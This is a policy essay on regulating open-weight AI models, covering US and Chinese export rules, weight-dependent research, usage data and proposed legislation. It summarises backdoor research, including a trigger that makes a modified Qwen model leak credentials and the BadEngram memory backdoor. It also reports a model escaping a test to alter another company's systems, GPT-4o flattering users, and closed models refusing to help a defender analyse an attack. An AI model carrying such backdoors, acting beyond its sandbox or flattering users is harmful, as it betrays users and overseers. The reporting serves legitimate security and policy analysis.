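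The only evidence about the effects of legal uncertainty is one ambiguous case. The coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told two congressional committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". An order made public in October had banned DeepSeek from the systems of federal civilian agencies, and Cursor may have expected wider rules. But SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, bought Cursor in August, so Cursor also had a commercial reason to drop a competitor's models.

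Rules can also make offering a model as a service more attractive than releasing its weights, or the reverse. In October 2026 China proposed requiring licences to export the weights of its most advanced models. Access through websites and programming interfaces would not be restricted, according to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*. The US review instead favours releasing weights, because it exempts American open-weight models.

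Tech Policy Press objects to the American exemption, citing a case from Meta. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because a testing company made a mistake, and it altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, which would then qualify for the exemption. It seems backwards to give the lighter review to the version nobody can recall. But the case is not evidence that Meta chose open weights to avoid a review, which is voluntary anyway. Companies also close models without regulatory pressure. Alibaba kept its best model proprietary in spring 2026, apparently for business reasons, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*.

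A proposed rule can change behaviour before it takes effect. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) points out that the Chinese draft does not cover technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to release large models before the rule is final. One of the draft's thresholds is two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), so a company could design a model to fall just below it. These arguments are about incentives and do not show that any company has done either.

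### Experiments that need the weights

Researchers cannot do some experiments through a chat window. To study a model's internal workings, they record the numbers it computes between question and answer, or change them to see how the answer changes. To test whether safeguards resist modification, they have to modify the weights. To repeat an experiment exactly, they need the same version of the model, which a hosted service may have replaced. For example, researchers outside OpenAI can no longer rerun tests on the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that companies do not release evaluations that outsiders can reproduce.

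The filtered-data experiment of 2025, the TamperBench toolkit of 2026 and two recent security studies described by Help Net Security all depended on modifying weights. In one of the security studies, ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented processor to hide a backdoor, a harmful behaviour activated by a trigger, in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the altered model ran in a coding tool, the trigger caused it to disclose the project's login credentials. In the other, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor called BadEngram in the built-in memory that some newer models use to retrieve learned information. In one experiment, they changed about 0.02% of the model's parameters.

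A strict standard for new releases would have affected these two studies differently. ProjectDiscovery used a small model from an older generation, and a rule about new models would not have removed existing copies. BadEngram attacks a kind of memory that appears in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so the researchers needed recent weights. But a rule that covered only the most dangerous models might not have applied to either of those two.

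Much useful research doesn't require access to a model's weights. The laboratory trial with 153 novices, for example, used hosted models. According to the Manhattan Institute, the security company CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet. That finding concerns only the model's output, though public weights let anyone check it on the same version.

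### What researchers lose under staged or vetted access

If a developer offers a model only as a hosted service at first, outsiders cannot study its internals or modify it until the developer releases the weights. According to SmarterX, Thinking Machines Lab planned its releases this way, starting with monitored access.

Vetted downloads, which Özcan and colleagues suggest for the most capable models, would allow all these experiments. But only other vetted researchers could repeat them, and a team could not publish a modified model for others to examine. A developer that decides who qualifies could leave out its critics, and researchers who fear losing access might soften their conclusions. In 2024, NTIA recommended that the US government help independent researchers and its own safety institute get access to certain closed-weight models.

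It is unclear how much restricting access to weights would harm research. One could count how many of a year's AI safety papers needed model weights, how many needed the weights of a frontier model, and how many of the teams in that last group would have met a typical vetting rule. If nearly all the papers could have used older models, the case for vetted access would be much stronger.

### Hugging Face's investigation

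Defenders also use open weights when they have no time to apply for access. Hugging Face did so in July 2026, using GLM-5.2 after closed-weight models refused to help analyse the attack on its systems. The Manhattan Institute adds that Hugging Face could run the model on its own servers, so it could analyse records of the attack without sending them to another company. This mattered because the attackers turned out to be agents from OpenAI, whose service Hugging Face might otherwise have used.

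A model that rarely refuses such requests would help an attacker just as much, so the case is evidence of a benefit and an example of the risk.

How much harm a stricter standard would have done in this case depends on what Hugging Face could have done without GLM-5.2, which was only about a month old. Hugging Face might have done the same analysis with an older open-weight model, but more slowly or with more mistakes. Vetted access to a closed model would have worked only if Hugging Face had enrolled beforehand, because approval that takes a week is little use to a company with an intruder in its network. Governments and developers could enrol defenders in advance, but the organisations least prepared for an attack are also the least likely to sign up.

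### Who uses open-weight models

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) found that American businesses already widely use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. The available figures measure different things.

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads on Hugging Face | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% Chinese open-weight models, 36.5% American |
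| Tokens on OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models | Late 2024 | 1.2% |
| Tokens on OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models | Peaks in 2025 | Nearly 30% |
| Weekly tokens on OpenRouter, all models from Chinese laboratories | April 2026 | More than 45% |
| American token requests on OpenRouter, all open-weight models | August 2026 | 60%, most of them to Chinese models |
| Tokens on Vercel's gateway, all open-weight models | 25 August 2026 | 54% |

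The first four rows use figures published by Hugging Face and OpenRouter and cited by the Manhattan Institute. The fifth is from the House report, as described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). The last is from *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, and covers a single day. OpenRouter and Vercel pass software developers' requests to many different models. Their customers can switch easily, so they are probably more sensitive to price than other users, and their choices may not represent the whole market. On the other hand, neither service's data includes what people run on their own computers.

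Price is a large part of the attraction of Chinese models. Uren reports that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through a programming interface. At 30 times the price, American models with 40% of the tokens would still take in about 95% of the revenue, and at five times the price they would take in 77%. Chinese developers can therefore lead in use while American companies keep most of the revenue. This comparison leaves out the cost of running a model on one's own hardware, which the committees did not evaluate.

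The committees asked Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (the maker of Cursor) how they choose models. All three named performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb contrasted the "limited flexibility" of proprietary models with the "full flexibility" of open-weight ones. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the companies' uses.

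A strict standard may harm small developers in two ways. Those that publish models would have to pay for tests, and those that build on other people's models would have fewer to choose from. The second group is probably much larger, judging by the number of models derived from Qwen. It also benefits because any hosting company can offer the same public model, and competition between these companies pushes prices towards the cost of computing.

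### Testing by the organisation that deploys the model

When a developer does little testing, joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA leaves much of the work to the organisation that runs the model. According to Help Net Security, the two companies sort the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types, and tell organisations to "establish provenance before behavior". An organisation should first check a cryptographic signature to confirm that its file matches the one the developer published. If the model has no signature, the organisation should record its integrity as an open risk. After deployment, it should keep filters, access limits and human oversight that it can update quickly, and watch for new variants and newly reported vulnerabilities.

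A signature shows that nobody altered the file after the developer signed it, but not that the original was harmless. Ordinary tests may also miss a backdoor. ProjectDiscovery's researchers wrote that if someone backdoored a model this way, "almost nothing you run today would notice". The Manhattan Institute knows of no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in a Chinese model, though such evidence would be hard to find with current methods.

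A large company can follow this kind of advice. DoorDash, for example, told the committees that it treats a model's outputs and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the model's files with cryptographic hashes, and uses several overlapping safeguards. A dental practice is unlikely to do the same and would have to rely on a hosting company or software supplier.

Testing by users also repeats work. If 10,000 organisations each spend $20,000 checking the same model, they spend $200 million in total, compared with $1 million for a thorough test by the developer. Some repetition is worthwhile because a hospital and a bank need to check different things. But none of it protects people from a criminal who deploys the same model, because the criminal will not follow the guidance. The guidance can therefore complement testing before release but cannot replace it. Microsoft sells hosting and NVIDIA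 sells chips for running models, so both have an interest in a division of labour that keeps releases frequent.

### Two American proposals

The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories legal protection in exchange for scheduled, independently evaluated releases. The protection would mainly be a safe harbour from antitrust law, which the laboratories want so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models without facing liability.

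An antitrust safe harbour is useful only if antitrust law discourages cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint safety testing even when it would clearly be beneficial. An article in Lawfare gives a possible example. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they covered only released models, perhaps because they were worried about regulators. They may equally have wanted to keep unreleased models secret from each other, and a safe harbour would not change that.

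The published models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and still safe enough to release. The institute thinks such a zone exists, "even if it is narrow", and CAISI's figures allow a rough check. CAISI put GLM-5.2 six months behind the frontier overall but only four months behind in hacking. When GLM-5.2 came out, a five-month-old leading American model would have been better overall and slightly worse at hacking. Publishing it would have given customers a better model overall without improving the best available hacking model. On these figures the zone was about two months wide, which is within the likely error of such estimates. The figures don't cover biology or price.

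The exchange of antitrust protection for a scheduled release also needs a rule for a model that fails its evaluation just before the release date. Without one, a laboratory could keep its protection while publishing nothing, or evaluators could face pressure to pass the model.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act was introduced in the House on 27 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026). A subcommittee passed it on 1 September and sent it to the full Energy and Commerce Committee, according to Office of Rep. Gabe Evans' *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026). The bill would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models and remove barriers to their use. It would also require the department to assess the risks of models from foreign adversaries and their safeguards against misuse, and to publish its findings.

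In the sponsor's summary, the comparison with American models covers adoption, cost, capabilities and performance, while the list of risks to assess applies to foreign ones. Global Times calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an obvious interest, but an American model with weak safeguards could do the same harm as a Chinese one. Deciding what counts as American is also hard in practice, since some of the largest American open releases of 2026 started from Chinese models.

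Mint reports that the House committees' proposed national open-weight initiative would include public computing power and shared evaluation infrastructure. If the government paid for the expensive parts of a test, a strict standard would be less of a burden on small developers that cannot afford their own laboratories.

### Countries that build on other countries' models

Several governments have funded national models that depend on Chinese weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* gives three examples. Configuration files revealed that Rakuten AI 3.0, which Japan's government helped fund, was a modified DeepSeek V3. The Japanese laboratory Abeja built another publicly funded model on Qwen, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is also built on Qwen.

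China's October draft could affect what such projects can use next. ChinaTalk reads it as requiring licences for any model that took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the global top ten on one of several measures. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a narrower rule, covering only models trained on data China considers important, and reports that exports involving open-source AI would get simplified or automatic licences. The effect could therefore range from extra paperwork to an end to the largest releases.

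Vivek Chilukuri's October analysis for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models. CNAS had raised the dilemma in July in *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026): as Chinese models approach the frontier, publishing them could spread abilities that Beijing cannot control.

Open weights protect an importing country against losing the model it already has. When the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's latest models in June, customers abroad lost a service they were using, and executives were "unnerved", according to IAPP's *China promotes AI sovereignty and open models*. A Chinese export ban would leave Rakuten's copy of a Chinese model working, but Japan would not get the next version, and an older model becomes less competitive within months. To gain lasting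 independence, a country would have to be able to improve a model itself, or at least switch between suppliers.

### Whether strict standards move development abroad

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules that penalise open weights would give other countries the lead in open models. Supporters of this argument usually cite the American controls on chip exports as a precedent. An article in Lawfare points out that the gap with China had narrowed after three years of these controls, and suggests that the controls may have sped this up. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, also begins its account of China's open-weight developers with the controls of October 2022. But OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later, which gave Chinese companies another strong reason to build language models. Chip controls are also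 only loosely comparable to a release standard, because they limit what a developer can buy rather than what it can publish.

The growth of Chinese models is poor evidence that a strict standard shifts use towards them. Their share on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% to nearly 30% before SB 53 took effect. No American law then required evidence of safety before anyone published weights, so a strict standard cannot have caused the rise. Price and licences are better explanations. Among releases above 20 billion parameters, 81% of Chinese models carry one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. American laboratories also chose to keep their best models closed, partly because they feared copying. A strict standard could still widen the existing gap.

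Users can move much faster than developers. A programmer can often switch to a foreign model by changing a few settings, but a laboratory that relocates needs staff, chips and money, and its government may object. The start-up Manus had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed. The claim is therefore more plausible about where people get their models than about where companies develop them.

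The argument that a strict American standard would send users to Chinese models assumes that China stays more permissive. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see China moving towards free release of basic models, security review of frontier models, and restriction of the most sensitive models to domestic use. If China follows through, a strict American standard would send fewer users there.

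### Whether an incident would do openness more damage

Some people who value openness support stricter standards because they fear the reaction to a disaster. The closest example of such a reaction is the June order against Anthropic's Fable 5. Third Way writes that the order followed another company's discovery of a jailbreak and did not rest on a systematic evaluation. But FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the government had removed the controls by early July. The attack on Hugging Face a few days later was more serious but did not lead to a ban on closed-weight models. These cases show that a crackdown can happen, but not that it is likely or would last.

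Both claims could be true. Suppose a strict standard prevents a share $s$ of open-weight releases each year, but lowers the yearly chance of a crackdown by $d$, and a crackdown would stop all releases for $T$ years. Even someone who cares only about the number of releases should prefer the strict standard if

$$d \times T > s$$

If $d$ is 4 percentage points and $s$ is 5% (both figures are invented), the strict standard is better if a crackdown lasts two years and worse if it lasts one.

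To estimate $s$, researchers could count releases by developers in each country before and after a new rule and compare the change with that in countries whose rules stayed the same. They could also ask developers which releases they cancelled and why. To estimate $d$ and $T$, they would need a list of serious AI incidents, with the government's response to each and how long it lasted. The list would have to include incidents after which governments did nothing, because otherwise crackdowns would look more common than they are.

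China may provide the first good test of whether users switch models when fewer open-weight models are released. If its final export rules reduce the number of large Chinese models that people can download, OpenRouter's data should show within months whether users switch to American open-weight models, pay for closed ones, or keep using the Chinese models they already have.
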